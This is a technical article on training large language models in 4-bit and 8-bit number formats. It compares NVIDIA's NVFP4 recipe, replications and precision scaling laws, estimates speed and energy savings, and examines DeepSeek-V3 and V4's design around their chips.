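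**Stochastic rounding** rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. A scaled gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.5 in 40% of cases and zero in the rest, which averages 0.2. Each error can be larger than with ordinary rounding, so NVIDIA applies stochastic rounding only to gradients. Using it on weights or activations made the 1.2B model diverge.

NVIDIA tested each measure by removing it from a 12B model that had already trained on 3.43 trillion tokens, and the loss got worse every time. Removing a measure did not always hurt smaller models. Random sign flips, for example, made no difference at 1.2B but helped at 12B.

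### The 12-billion-parameter test

In its main experiment, NVIDIA trained a 12B model twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8, each time on 10 trillion tokens. The model combines attention layers with Mamba-2 (state-space) layers. Each run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which is around a fiftieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The FP8 copy used E4M3 throughout, although NVIDIA, Arm and Intel had recommended E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients when they proposed FP8 in 2022. The extra range was probably unnecessary because the copy had a separate scale for every 128 gradients and every 128 × 128 block of weights.

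For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% in the last fifth, when NVIDIA gradually reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update). NVIDIA then tested both models using BF16 arithmetic.

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
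| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Coding, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the lower coding score, and its later experiments make this plausible. When it trained two other models three times each with the same recipe, coding averages varied by about 6% from run to run, more than the 4.8% drop here. The higher multilingual score could also be noise, so it is weak evidence that 4-bit training helps.

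The comparison with FP8 is relevant to most developers, since many already train in 8 bits. It doesn't measure the full loss in quality relative to BF16, because the FP8 model may also have lost some quality.

The widening at the end matters because the final loss is that of the model the developer will use. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on selected examples. Average scores over three runs on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were 62.4% for NVFP4 and 60.5% for BF16. On the 2025 competition, they were 46.5% for NVFP4 and 47.7% for BF16.

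Researchers disagree about which part of the arithmetic causes the late gap. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) point to the gradients. They found that 4-bit training becomes less effective once the size of the gradient falls below about √3 times the rounding noise, and they recovered the loss by raising the precision of the backward pass. NVIDIA saw no such improvement from raising backward precision. Its gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5% when it switched only the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, which put about 6% of the run's arithmetic in 16 bits. Switching both passes closed the gap.

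### The Mosaic recipe

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mosaic, which combines NVIDIA's recipe with newer methods. The paper compares Mosaic and NVIDIA's recipe with BF16 on an 8B model and on a 30B mixture of experts that uses about 3B parameters per token. Each model was trained on up to 1 trillion tokens.

Mosaic keeps the last 15% of the layers in BF16 but changes most of the other measures:

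- It gives weights the finer blocks of 16, then rounds the already rounded weights again for the backward pass, which keeps the two versions close.
- It applies Hadamard transforms to both backward multiplications, in groups of 128 and with new random signs throughout training.
- It replaces stochastic rounding of gradients with MS-EDEN, which combines random transforms with a small correction to each block's scale. The average is still correct, but individual errors are smaller.
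- For weights and activations it uses Four Over Six, which lets each block choose whether its largest number becomes 6 or 4.

The Hadamard example shows why that choice helps. The transformed numbers were (16, 13, 15, 16). If 16 is scaled to 6, then 13 becomes 4.9, which rounds down to 4 because the format has no value between 4 and 6. If 16 is scaled to 4, then 13 becomes 3.25 and rounds to 3, a much smaller error. Transforming back then gives (30, 2, −2, 2), and the squared error falls from 6.4 to 2.

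Mosaic finished less than 1.2% above BF16 on the 8B model and less than 0.81% above it on the mixture of experts. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. Repeat runs differed by less than 0.07%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On benchmarks, however, the two 4-bit recipes differed by more than the variation between repeat runs in only two of twelve comparisons.

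When Agrusa and colleagues trained the 8B model with every layer in 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They conclude that better rounding alone can't replace the high-precision layers. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker recipes often looked better at first, so a short experiment can reveal an unstable recipe but can't identify the best one.

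NVIDIA wrote the 12B report alone and employs seven of the ten authors of the Mosaic paper. Neither study measured energy.

### Evidence from outside NVIDIA

In the closest replication, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8B Llama-type model on 160 billion tokens with NVIDIA's own software. The final loss was 0.87% higher than in BF16 training when the last four of the 32 blocks were kept in BF16, and 1.34% higher when every block was in 4 bits.

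| Experiment | Model | Tokens | Baseline | Weight layers in BF16 | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2025 recipe | 12B | 10 trillion | FP8 | 16% | slightly above 1.5% |
| NVIDIA, 2025 recipe | 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | 15% | about 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 2025 recipe | 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | 15% | about 1.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, Mosaic | 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | 15% | below 1.2% |
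| Agrusa and colleagues, Mosaic | 30B mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | 15% | below 0.81% |
| Hu, NVIDIA's software | 8B | 160 billion | BF16 | 12.5% | 0.87% |
| Hu, NVIDIA's software | 8B | 160 billion | BF16 | none | 1.34% |

Hu's results agree with NVIDIA's but probably understate the final gap. Hu kept the learning rate constant to the end, while in NVIDIA's runs the gap grew as the learning rate fell. Hu's run with every block in 4 bits also stopped at about half the length at which Agrusa and colleagues' 8B model diverged. Hu trained only once with each recipe, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

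In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State University and AMD reached a different conclusion about randomness. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI355X, converting one multiplication at a time from FP8 to MXFP4, and counted the tokens the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Multiplications in MXFP4 | Extra tokens compared with FP8 |
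|---|---|
| Forward | 8–9% |
| Forward and input gradients | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% |
| All three, stochastic rounding | did not reach the target |
| All three, random Hadamard transform | did not reach the target |
| All three, Hadamard transform without random signs | 8–9% |

In the runs on AMD's chips, converting the weight gradients did the most damage, whereas NVIDIA traced most of its loss gap to the forward pass. Both teams found that Hadamard transforms helped with weight gradients. But NVIDIA considers stochastic rounding essential and found random signs helpful, while in the AMD runs either one prevented the model from reaching the target. Randomness can't always be harmful, because the 2025 paper *Training LLMs with MXFP4* used both methods in the backward pass of models with up to 6.7B parameters and reports a result almost as good as BF16. The conflict may come from details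 such as which tables each team rounded at random, or from MXFP4's coarser scales. Cim and colleagues warn against treating any FP4 recipe as universal.

A more basic objection is that the eight FP4 magnitudes are unevenly spaced. Every number from 3.5 to 5 rounds to 4, though the middle of that interval is 4.25, so rounding makes these numbers smaller on average. Ant Group's Ling Team (2026) argues in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* that such errors multiply from layer to layer and that Hadamard transforms amplify them. In its tests on a 124B mixture-of-experts model, evenly spaced 4-bit values gave a significantly smaller loss gap. Blackwell, Rubin and AMD's MI350 series are built around the uneven values. If the Ling Team is right, chip makers put much of their new 4-bit capacity into a format that isn't the best one for training.

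NVFP4's block design has support from outside NVIDIA. Chmiel and colleagues, then at Intel and the Technion in Israel, trained models in FP4 on up to 200 billion tokens and found that blocks of 16 with E4M3 scales worked best. *Quartet II* (2026), the paper that introduced MS-EDEN, is less independent than it looks. Its acknowledgements list two NVIDIA employees who advised on methods and reviewed the manuscript, both of whom also co-wrote the Mosaic paper.

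### Changing the model to suit the format

Developers can also choose an architecture that produces fewer outliers. A normalised transformer repeatedly rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length, which limits how large any one number can become. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) reports that a 1.2B-parameter model of this kind, trained on 1 trillion tokens, had a smaller relative error in NVFP4 than a standard model. The normalised model needed neither Hadamard transforms nor the scale for the whole table, so the chip could skip some of the work around each multiplication.

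NVIDIA has since released a 4B normalised transformer trained on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, including in its first and last layers (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Dory1.0-4B*). That is 15 times as many tokens as the 8B model of Agrusa and colleagues had processed when it began to diverge. The need for high-precision layers may therefore depend on the architecture, though the two models also differ in size and other settings.

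### Rare facts and the limits of validation loss

Two models with similar losses can differ in what they have learned. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times. They measured how many more times a fact had to appear in training for a 4-bit model to recall it as reliably as a BF16 model.

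With NVFP4, the model needed 1.32 times as many exposures when it trained on biographies alone, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. The losses differed by only 0.5% and 2%. Part of the increase in exposures came from 4-bit rounding during the test. When both models were tested in BF16, as in NVIDIA's tests, the factors were 1.26 and 1.30. With FP8, the factor was only 1.11, which was barely distinguishable from no effect.

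This drawback is hard to see in the loss, which averages over all tokens. In the experiment with biographies alone, half the tokens that stated a fact were for facts the model had seen 256 times. Both versions knew those facts, and rare facts contributed little to the average.

Lu and Zhang trace much of the problem to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Rounding noise inflates that estimate, which makes every step smaller, and also makes each step's direction less accurate. A higher learning rate can correct the step size but not the direction. In tests with twice the noise of NVFP4, the less accurate direction accounted for about two-thirds of the harm to training, and raising the learning rate did not help.

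In the biographies-only experiment, an adapted version of NVIDIA's recipe removed 60% of the loss gap but only 42% of the extra exposures. After a late switch to BF16, rare facts that the model had seen only before the switch remained as poorly learned as if it had stayed in 4 bits. A developer who follows NVIDIA's advice to switch near the end of training could therefore match the loss of an 8-bit model but get a model that knows fewer rare facts.

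These models had at most about 100 million parameters, and the main ones had about 40 million. Lu and Zhang also simulated 4-bit rounding in software. Their multipliers can't be applied directly to a frontier model, but they are a reason to test recall of rare facts as well as loss.

### Speed-ups in practice

NVIDIA's 12B report covers accuracy but gives no running times. Teams that measured speed found gains far below the four-fold and six-fold hardware rates.

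| Measurement | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fishman and colleagues, NVFP4 | BF16 | 1.2× |
| Hu, NVIDIA's software, last four blocks in BF16 | BF16 | 1.44× |
| Hu, NVIDIA's software, all blocks in 4 bits | BF16 | 1.47× |
| Hu, fastest custom software | BF16 | 2.0× |
| Cim and colleagues, MXFP4 | FP8 | 1.2× |

Attention and other 16-bit work take as long as before. The chip must also find scales, round the numbers and arrange them in two layouts, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. If separate programs handle these steps, each writes its results to HBM and the next reads them back. Hu's custom software combines the steps to avoid most of that traffic. One version, using MXFP4, reached 86% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is at most 22% of the 4-bit peak on hardware whose 4-bit rate is four times its 16-bit rate, but its final loss was 2.11% higher than with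 BF16.

A faster training step saves less if the model then needs more steps. Cim and colleagues' training ran 20% faster than FP8 but needed 8–9% more tokens, so the whole run was only about 10% faster. Hu's 1.44-fold speedup would reduce energy by 31% if the chips drew the same power in both formats, but the 4-bit model would still have the higher loss. Closing such a gap can take many more tokens. In NVIDIA's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more.

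## Scaling laws for precision and the net saving from fewer bits

Training in fewer bits saves energy only if the gain from faster arithmetic outweighs the harm to learning. Researchers estimate this trade-off with precision scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, training data and bit width. Published estimates of the best width range from 4 to 8 bits. Moving from 8 bits to 4 probably cuts a training run's energy use by between a tenth and a third, but it may save nothing if the developer makes up the lost accuracy with extra training.

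### How researchers fit a precision scaling law

Researchers train small models of several sizes on several amounts of text and repeat each combination at different bit widths. They then fit one formula to the final losses. Leaving out the bit width, the usual formula is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + L₀

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large they become, because text is never fully predictable.

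Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted the first such law to include the bit width used in training. They trained 465 models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens in 3 to 16 bits. In their law, low precision makes a model behave like a smaller one. They replace N with the number of effective parameters, the size of a full-precision model that would reach the same loss:

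effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(0.30 − P/2.67)) × (1 − e^(1.41 − P/2.21)) × (1 − e^(2.42 − P/0.96))

P is the bit width. The three factors are for the weights, the activations, and the keys and values that the attention layers compute for each token. At 8 bits their product is 0.83, so a model with 100 million parameters learns like one with 83 million.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute used for arithmetic is proportional to the bit width. Halving the width would then let the same amount of compute train twice as many parameters on the same text. The best width is therefore the one with the most effective parameters per bit.

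| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective parameters per bit (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 61% | 1.64 |
| 7 | 74% | 1.70 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 12 | 97% | 1.30 |
| 16 | 99% | 1.00 |

The best width is 7 to 8 bits, and 4 bits does worse than 16. The best width was again close to 7 or 8 bits in a check with floating-point formats and models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

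Real chips offer fewer choices of precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that 6-bit multiplication is no faster than 8-bit on Blackwell, so going below 8 bits speeds up multiplication only at 4 bits. To beat 8-bit training, 4-bit training would need an effective share above 41% if it runs at four times the BF16 rate, or above 28% at six times. The 19% in the table falls short of both, but it comes from simple integer rounding, without the measures that later 4-bit recipes use.

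### Why later laws give different answers

Three studies from 2025 lowered the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, from Tencent and three universities, fitted a law named Capybara, which has separate terms for exponent and mantissa bits, to 358 training runs. *QuEST* used a better rounding method for weights and activations. *Quartet*, by Castro, Panferov and colleagues, rounded the inputs of all three multiplications in each linear layer to MXFP4.

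| Study | What it rounds | Best width | Does the best width change with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights, activations and attention, forward pass only | 7–8 bits | Only if the model's size is fixed |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | Three of the six multiplication inputs | 4–8 bits | Yes, it rises slowly with compute |
| *QuEST* | Weights and activations, forward pass only | About 4 bits | No, by the form of its law |
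| Castro and colleagues | All six multiplication inputs | 4 or 8 bits | Yes, with model size and tokens per parameter |

The Capybara law adds a penalty for low precision to the usual formula:

loss = 69.2 / N^0.237 + 68,973 / D^0.516 + 1.91 + penalty

penalty = (D^0.516 / N^0.237) × log₂(block size) / (11,335 × (E + 0.5)^3.19 × (M + 0.5)^2.95)

E and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The penalty grows with the amount of data, which *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* attributes to the model packing more knowledge into each parameter. The best bit width therefore rises only slightly with the compute budget. With blocks of 128 numbers, it is 4.2 bits for a run of 10^21 FLOP and 5.6 bits for one of 10^26.

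Because the penalty keeps growing, more data eventually makes a model worse. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts that this happens after 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4.

NVIDIA's 12B model tests the Capybara law at a larger scale. For NVFP4's layout with blocks of 16, the law predicts that the loss starts to rise after about 1.2 trillion tokens and is about 5% above the loss of an 8-bit model after 10 trillion. The actual gap was slightly above 1.5%. The Capybara runs used plain rounding to the nearest value, without the extra measures in NVIDIA's recipe. A precision law is therefore specific to a training recipe as well as a number format.

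The Capybara experiments also left one input of every multiplication in 16 bits. GPUs need both inputs in the same precision, so training this way would save no arithmetic on current chips. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic. Both teams simulated the rounding in software.

Castro and colleagues treat the two passes separately. In their law, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data:

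loss = (A / (N × parameter efficiency)^α + B / (D × data efficiency)^β)^γ + L₀

Parameter efficiency and data efficiency are both 1 at full precision and lower in narrow formats. Suppose 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit in both the forward and backward passes. A developer can then train a model twice as large on the same number of tokens in the same time. If the parameter efficiency is above one half, the larger model more than offsets the effect of rounding in the forward pass. Data efficiency is still lower, but this matters little when data is plentiful.

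This reasoning favours 4 bits for models trained on many tokens per parameter, whereas Kumar and colleagues find that such models need more bits. Much of the conflict arises because Kumar and colleagues fix the number of parameters in that calculation, so the compute saved by using fewer bits can only go towards more tokens. Castro and colleagues instead fix the resources needed to run the model and let its size grow as the number of bits falls. They suggest that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model family, but this is a long extrapolation because they fitted their law to models with 30 to 200 million parameters.

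*Quartet II* shows that a better training recipe can reduce the accuracy lost to fewer bits without a new chip. On normally distributed numbers, its MS-EDEN method has an average squared error of 0.0094, compared with 0.0235 for stochastic rounding. In the forward pass, blocks of 16 with Four Over Six have an error of 0.0076, compared with 0.0124 for NVIDIA's 16 × 16 weight blocks. The largest models tested had 1.9 billion parameters and trained on 38 billion tokens.

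Work in 2026 still uses the idea of effective parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies it to models in which only the weights are rounded, and counts the bits that block scales take up. Rounding only the weights makes a finished model cheaper to run but doesn't speed up its training. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) begins a mathematical analysis in a much simpler setting than a language model, and describes current understanding as mostly empirical.

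### Only part of the run speeds up

The laws assume that a faster multiplication rate speeds up the whole run. If multiplications that can run in 4 bits take 70% of the time, doubling their speed gives

1 / (0.70/2 + 0.30) = 1.54

If multiplication takes 70% of a run's time, tripling its speed makes the whole run 1.88 times as fast. Even infinitely fast multiplication would make the run only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30% takes as long as before.

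NVIDIA's timings of Llama 3.1 405B allow a better estimate of the share of step time spent on multiplications. Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubled the peak rate but made each training step only 1.58 times as fast. If the multiplications ran exactly twice as fast, they took 73% of the BF16 step and 58% of the shorter FP8 step. The 58% share is the relevant one for a developer moving from 8 bits to 4.

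Most successful recipes also keep about 15% of the layers in higher precision. NVIDIA suggests either BF16 or 8-bit numbers for them. If those layers use 8-bit numbers, the share falls to 49%.

| Share of time that speeds up | 4-bit rate 2× the 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate 3× the 8-bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, assumed | 1.54× | 1.88× |
| 58%, inferred from the Llama timings | 1.41× | 1.63× |
| 49%, with 15% of layers kept in 8 bits | 1.33× | 1.49× |

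The middle column matches NVIDIA's GB200 and the right-hand column its GB300. Both columns leave out the time the chip spends finding scales and converting numbers. Cim and colleagues measured 1.2 times the speed of FP8 on AMD's chips, the result expected if only a third of the run had sped up. Castro and colleagues cite an earlier 4-bit integer method that ran multiplications 2.2 times as fast as FP16 but made training at most 35% faster overall, which implies that at most 48% of the run sped up.

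### The compute needed to close a loss gap

A developer can make up for a higher loss by training a larger model or using more data. The simplest estimate assumes that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Closing a 1% gap then takes

1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.22

times as much compute, or 22% more. A gap of 1.5% takes 35% more.

The estimate rises sharply if part of the loss is irreducible, because the extra compute can only lower the rest. The factor becomes

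extra compute = (1 + gap × total loss / reducible loss)^(1/a)

where a is the rate at which the reducible loss falls with compute. With the Capybara constants, a well-balanced run of 10^24 FLOP in BF16 has a loss of 2.10, of which only 0.19 is reducible. A 1% gap is 0.021, or 11% of the reducible part. With a equal to 0.162, closing it takes 1.9 times the compute.

| Compute of the run (FLOP) | No irreducible loss, exponent 0.05 | Capybara constants | Constants of Kumar and colleagues |
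|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.22× | 1.3× | 1.9× |
| 10^24 | 1.22× | 1.9× | 14× |
| 10^26 | 1.22× | 3.4× | 230× |

*Compute needed to close a 1% loss gap, relative to the original run.*

The lower right-hand figures are not credible as forecasts, because the largest runs used to fit these constants took only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for Capybara and 3 × 10^19 for Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their constants depend on the model and the data. The direction of the trend is more reliable. If the gap stays at 1% as runs grow, closing it takes more compute, because less of the loss is left to remove.

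In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4 on an 8B model, at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, training on 36% more tokens made up about one percentage point of loss. This implies an exponent of about 0.032, so closing a 1% gap takes 37% more compute and closing a 1.5% gap takes 60% more. Under the Capybara constants, a model of that size would have needed four times the tokens, so the constants clearly don't transfer to NVIDIA's models. NVIDIA's measured figure is the better guide, though it comes from one model and compares two 4-bit formats.

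### Net saving from 8 bits to 4

The net gain is the speed-up divided by the extra compute. The table uses the 49% share because the experiments with gaps of 1% to 1.5% mostly kept about 15% of their layers in higher precision. The last two rows show a different remedy, finishing the run in BF16, with BF16 steps assumed to take 1.58 times as long as 8-bit steps, as in the Llama timings.

| How the developer handles the gap | 4-bit rate 2× the 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate 3× the 8-bit rate |
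|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 1.33× | 1.49× |
| Closes 1% with more compute, exponent 0.05 | 1.09× | 1.22× |
| Closes 1% with more compute, exponent 0.032 | 0.97× | 1.09× |
| Closes 1.5% with more compute, exponent 0.032 | 0.83× | 0.93× |
| Trains the last 18% in BF16 | 1.11× | 1.20× |
| Trains the last 1% in BF16 | 1.31× | 1.47× |

Values below 1 mean that 4-bit training takes longer than 8-bit training to reach the same loss. If the chips draw the same power in both formats, a gain of 1.33 saves 25% of the energy and a gain of 1.49 saves 33%.

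Extra compute is an inefficient way to close the gap. NVIDIA matched the loss of its 8-bit model by switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training, which would still leave an energy saving of 10% to 17%. Switching for less than the last 1% left the loss only slightly higher and added almost no time. NVIDIA suggests that 8-bit numbers might also work for the final stage, which would raise the gain with an 18% switch to 1.25 or 1.37.

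A developer might also reasonably accept the gap in loss. NVIDIA's 12B model scored about the same on most benchmarks whether it was trained in 4-bit or 8-bit precision, despite the 1.5% difference in loss. If users can't notice the difference, using 60% more compute to remove it makes little sense.

Similar benchmark scores can't rule out a small loss in quality, however, because the scores are noisy. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same 8B model three times with the same 4-bit recipe, its MMLU-Pro scores varied by 9.8% and its MMLU scores by 2.2%. Lu and Zhang's results on rare facts are one reason to expect a small loss in quality, even after a late switch to BF16.

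The earlier step from 16 bits to 8 offered a better trade-off between savings and quality. It made training 1.58 times as fast in NVIDIA's timings, a 37% energy saving at constant power, and developers now widely accept the quality of 8-bit models. Going further, to a 4-bit run that finishes in BF16, brings the total gain over 16-bit training to about 1.8 to 1.9 times, on chips whose peak 4-bit rate is four to six times their 16-bit rate.

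## Reports from models designed around their chips

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 MW by EPRI's estimate, far less than Llama 3.1 405B, almost entirely because it required fewer FLOP. Both runs used about the same energy per FLOP, although DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit precision and Meta trained Llama in 16-bit.

Developers' reports on full-scale runs cover training at larger scales than controlled experiments reach, but they lack a control run. When training a model takes millions of GPU-hours, the developer doesn't repeat it to measure the effect of one design choice. The evidence for each choice comes from smaller tests or from arithmetic on the published figures.

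### Fitting V3 to the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with export rules. The H800 multiplies 16-bit and 8-bit matrices as fast as the H100, but the links between GPUs in a server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token.

The H800's limited precision in addition was a problem for FP8 training. Its tensor cores keep only about 14 bits when they sum 8-bit products, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the fractional part at 13 bits. With 13 fractional bits, a running total of 4,096 can change only in steps of 0.5, so adding a product of 0.4 leaves it unchanged. In DeepSeek's test, which summed 4,096 products at a time, the largest error was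 nearly 2%.

DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary cores after every 128 products and continues adding in FP32. It also applies the scale factors at this step, because the H800's tensor cores can't apply such fine-grained scales. There is one factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. While one group of threads does this work, another keeps the tensor cores busy.

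DeepSeek compared this recipe with BF16 on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens. The losses differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within normal variation between runs. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3 itself for comparison.

DeepSeek designed the model, as well as the software, around the slow connections between servers. It spreads each layer's 256 experts over eight servers, and a small routing network picks eight experts for each token. Links inside a server are about four times as fast as those between servers, so DeepSeek limits each token to the four servers whose experts score highest for it. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster links then pass it on to the right GPUs. This limit halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but it sometimes excludes an expert that the router would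 otherwise have picked.

Even so, communication takes about as long as computation. If the GPUs did one after the other, their arithmetic circuits would sit idle half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so that one sends data while the other multiplies. This overlap requires 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle communication instead of arithmetic. The GPUs still spend about a tenth of each 19.9-second training step waiting.

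V3 also saves memory by compressing the keys and values used in attention to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This mainly helps when people use the finished model. To save memory during training, DeepSeek recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them, and stores others in 8 bits. This frees enough memory that DeepSeek doesn't have to split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, a common technique that needs faster links than the H800 has.

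Zhao and colleagues tested LogFMT, a format that stores the logarithm of each number, on models with about 7 billion parameters. At eight bits, it gave better training accuracy than either FP8 layout. But DeepSeek left it out because the GPU computes logarithms and exponentials slowly, and the conversions could have added 50% to 100% overhead to communication.

### Fewer FLOP or fewer joules per FLOP?

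The published figures are detailed enough to separate the two savings.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Total FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10.3 |
| GPU-hours | 30.8 million | 2.66 million | 11.6 |
| GPUs | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8.0 |
| Days | 78 | 54 | 1.4 |

If an H800 draws as much power as an H100, then based on GPU-hours, Meta's model took 11.6 times as much energy to train as V3. It used 10.3 times as many FLOP. The remaining factor of 1.13 probably comes from how the two companies count hours, not from a saving in joules per FLOP. V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that speed 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly the 2.66 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports. DeepSeek's figure therefore leaves no time for failures and restarts, which Meta's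 hours appear to include.

Comparing speeds while the GPUs were running avoids this problem. V3 did 385 useful teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 432 including the part of the attention arithmetic that the model doesn't need. Llama did about 400. The two runs were therefore within about 10% of each other in joules per FLOP.

FP8 may still have saved a good deal of energy, but nobody has trained V3 in BF16 on the same GPUs to compare. In NVIDIA's timings, FP8 made training steps for Llama 3.1 405B 1.58 times as fast. If V3 gained as much, it would have run at only about 244 teraFLOP/s in BF16. On that assumption, the heavy communication of a mixture of experts over slow links made V3 roughly two-fifths slower than Llama, and FP8 made up for the loss.

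Co-design also explains at most part of the tenfold reduction in FLOP. A mixture of experts does less arithmetic per token on any chip, and better data or training methods may have helped V3 match Llama. DeepSeek's co-design kept communication time from offsetting this saving in arithmetic. The GPU-hours also exclude earlier research and trial runs.

V3's power draw was below Llama's by a smaller factor than its energy use was, because DeepSeek finished training sooner. At the 1,700 watts per GPU used for Llama, V3's 2,048 GPUs would need 3.5 MW, which is close to EPRI's figure and an eighth of the power needed for Llama's 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek could have trained V3 over 78 days with about 1,400 GPUs and 2.4 MW.

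### Requests to chip makers

Both V3 papers list changes that DeepSeek wants in future chips. Some chips already offer part of what it asked for.

| DeepSeek's request | Chips that offer it |
|---|---|
| Wider sums in FP8 multiplication | Zhao and colleagues name none |
| Scale factors applied inside the tensor core | NVIDIA's Blackwell |
| Separate circuits for communication | Google's TPUs, which use their SparseCores for it |
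| Faster links across more GPUs | In part, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s each |
| Conversion to 8 bits while data moves from memory | None named; in 2026 Hu still combined conversion steps in software for 4-bit training |

Chip makers did not add these features on DeepSeek's advice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that NVIDIA had already announced block scaling for Blackwell. Google had given its SparseCores communication work years earlier. Chips take two to three years to go from design to deployment, so any chip that responds directly to a request from December 2024 would only just be arriving.

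DeepSeek's requests to chip makers have also changed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that splits the experts into small groups and computes one group while the next group's data is still being transferred. With this software and a redesigned division of work among the GPUs, DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many servers each token can be sent to. It now argues that chip makers should stop adding bandwidth once there is enough for data transfers to finish during computation.

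The condition follows from the model's dimensions. Processing one token in one expert takes 6 × h × d FLOP, where h is the width of the model and d the width of the expert. Sending the token out in FP8 and returning the result in BF16 takes 3 × h bytes. Communication stays hidden if

peak FLOP/s / bandwidth ≤ (6 × h × d) / (3 × h) = 2 × d

For V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, d is 3,072, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for 6.1 teraFLOP/s. A B200 with an 8-bit peak of 4,500 teraFLOP/s would need about 730 GB/s, less than the GB200 NVL72 provides. A model designer can also reduce the bandwidth needed by making each expert wider.

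*DeepSeek-V4* also asks for more power headroom, because software that keeps arithmetic, memory and network busy at once pushes the chip to its power limit, and the chip then slows itself down. Better overlap of these operations can thus shorten a run while raising the power each chip draws, an effect that a calculation based on rated watts doesn't show.

### DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which is three times as much as V3. V4's training framework builds on V3's, which suggests that DeepSeek again used FP8 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

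During post-training, the shorter stage that turns the model into an assistant, DeepSeek rounds the expert weights to four-bit numbers (FP4) so that the model learns to work with the rounded weights. Current chips multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, so for now FP4 mainly saves memory. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make FP4-by-FP8 multiplication a third more efficient.

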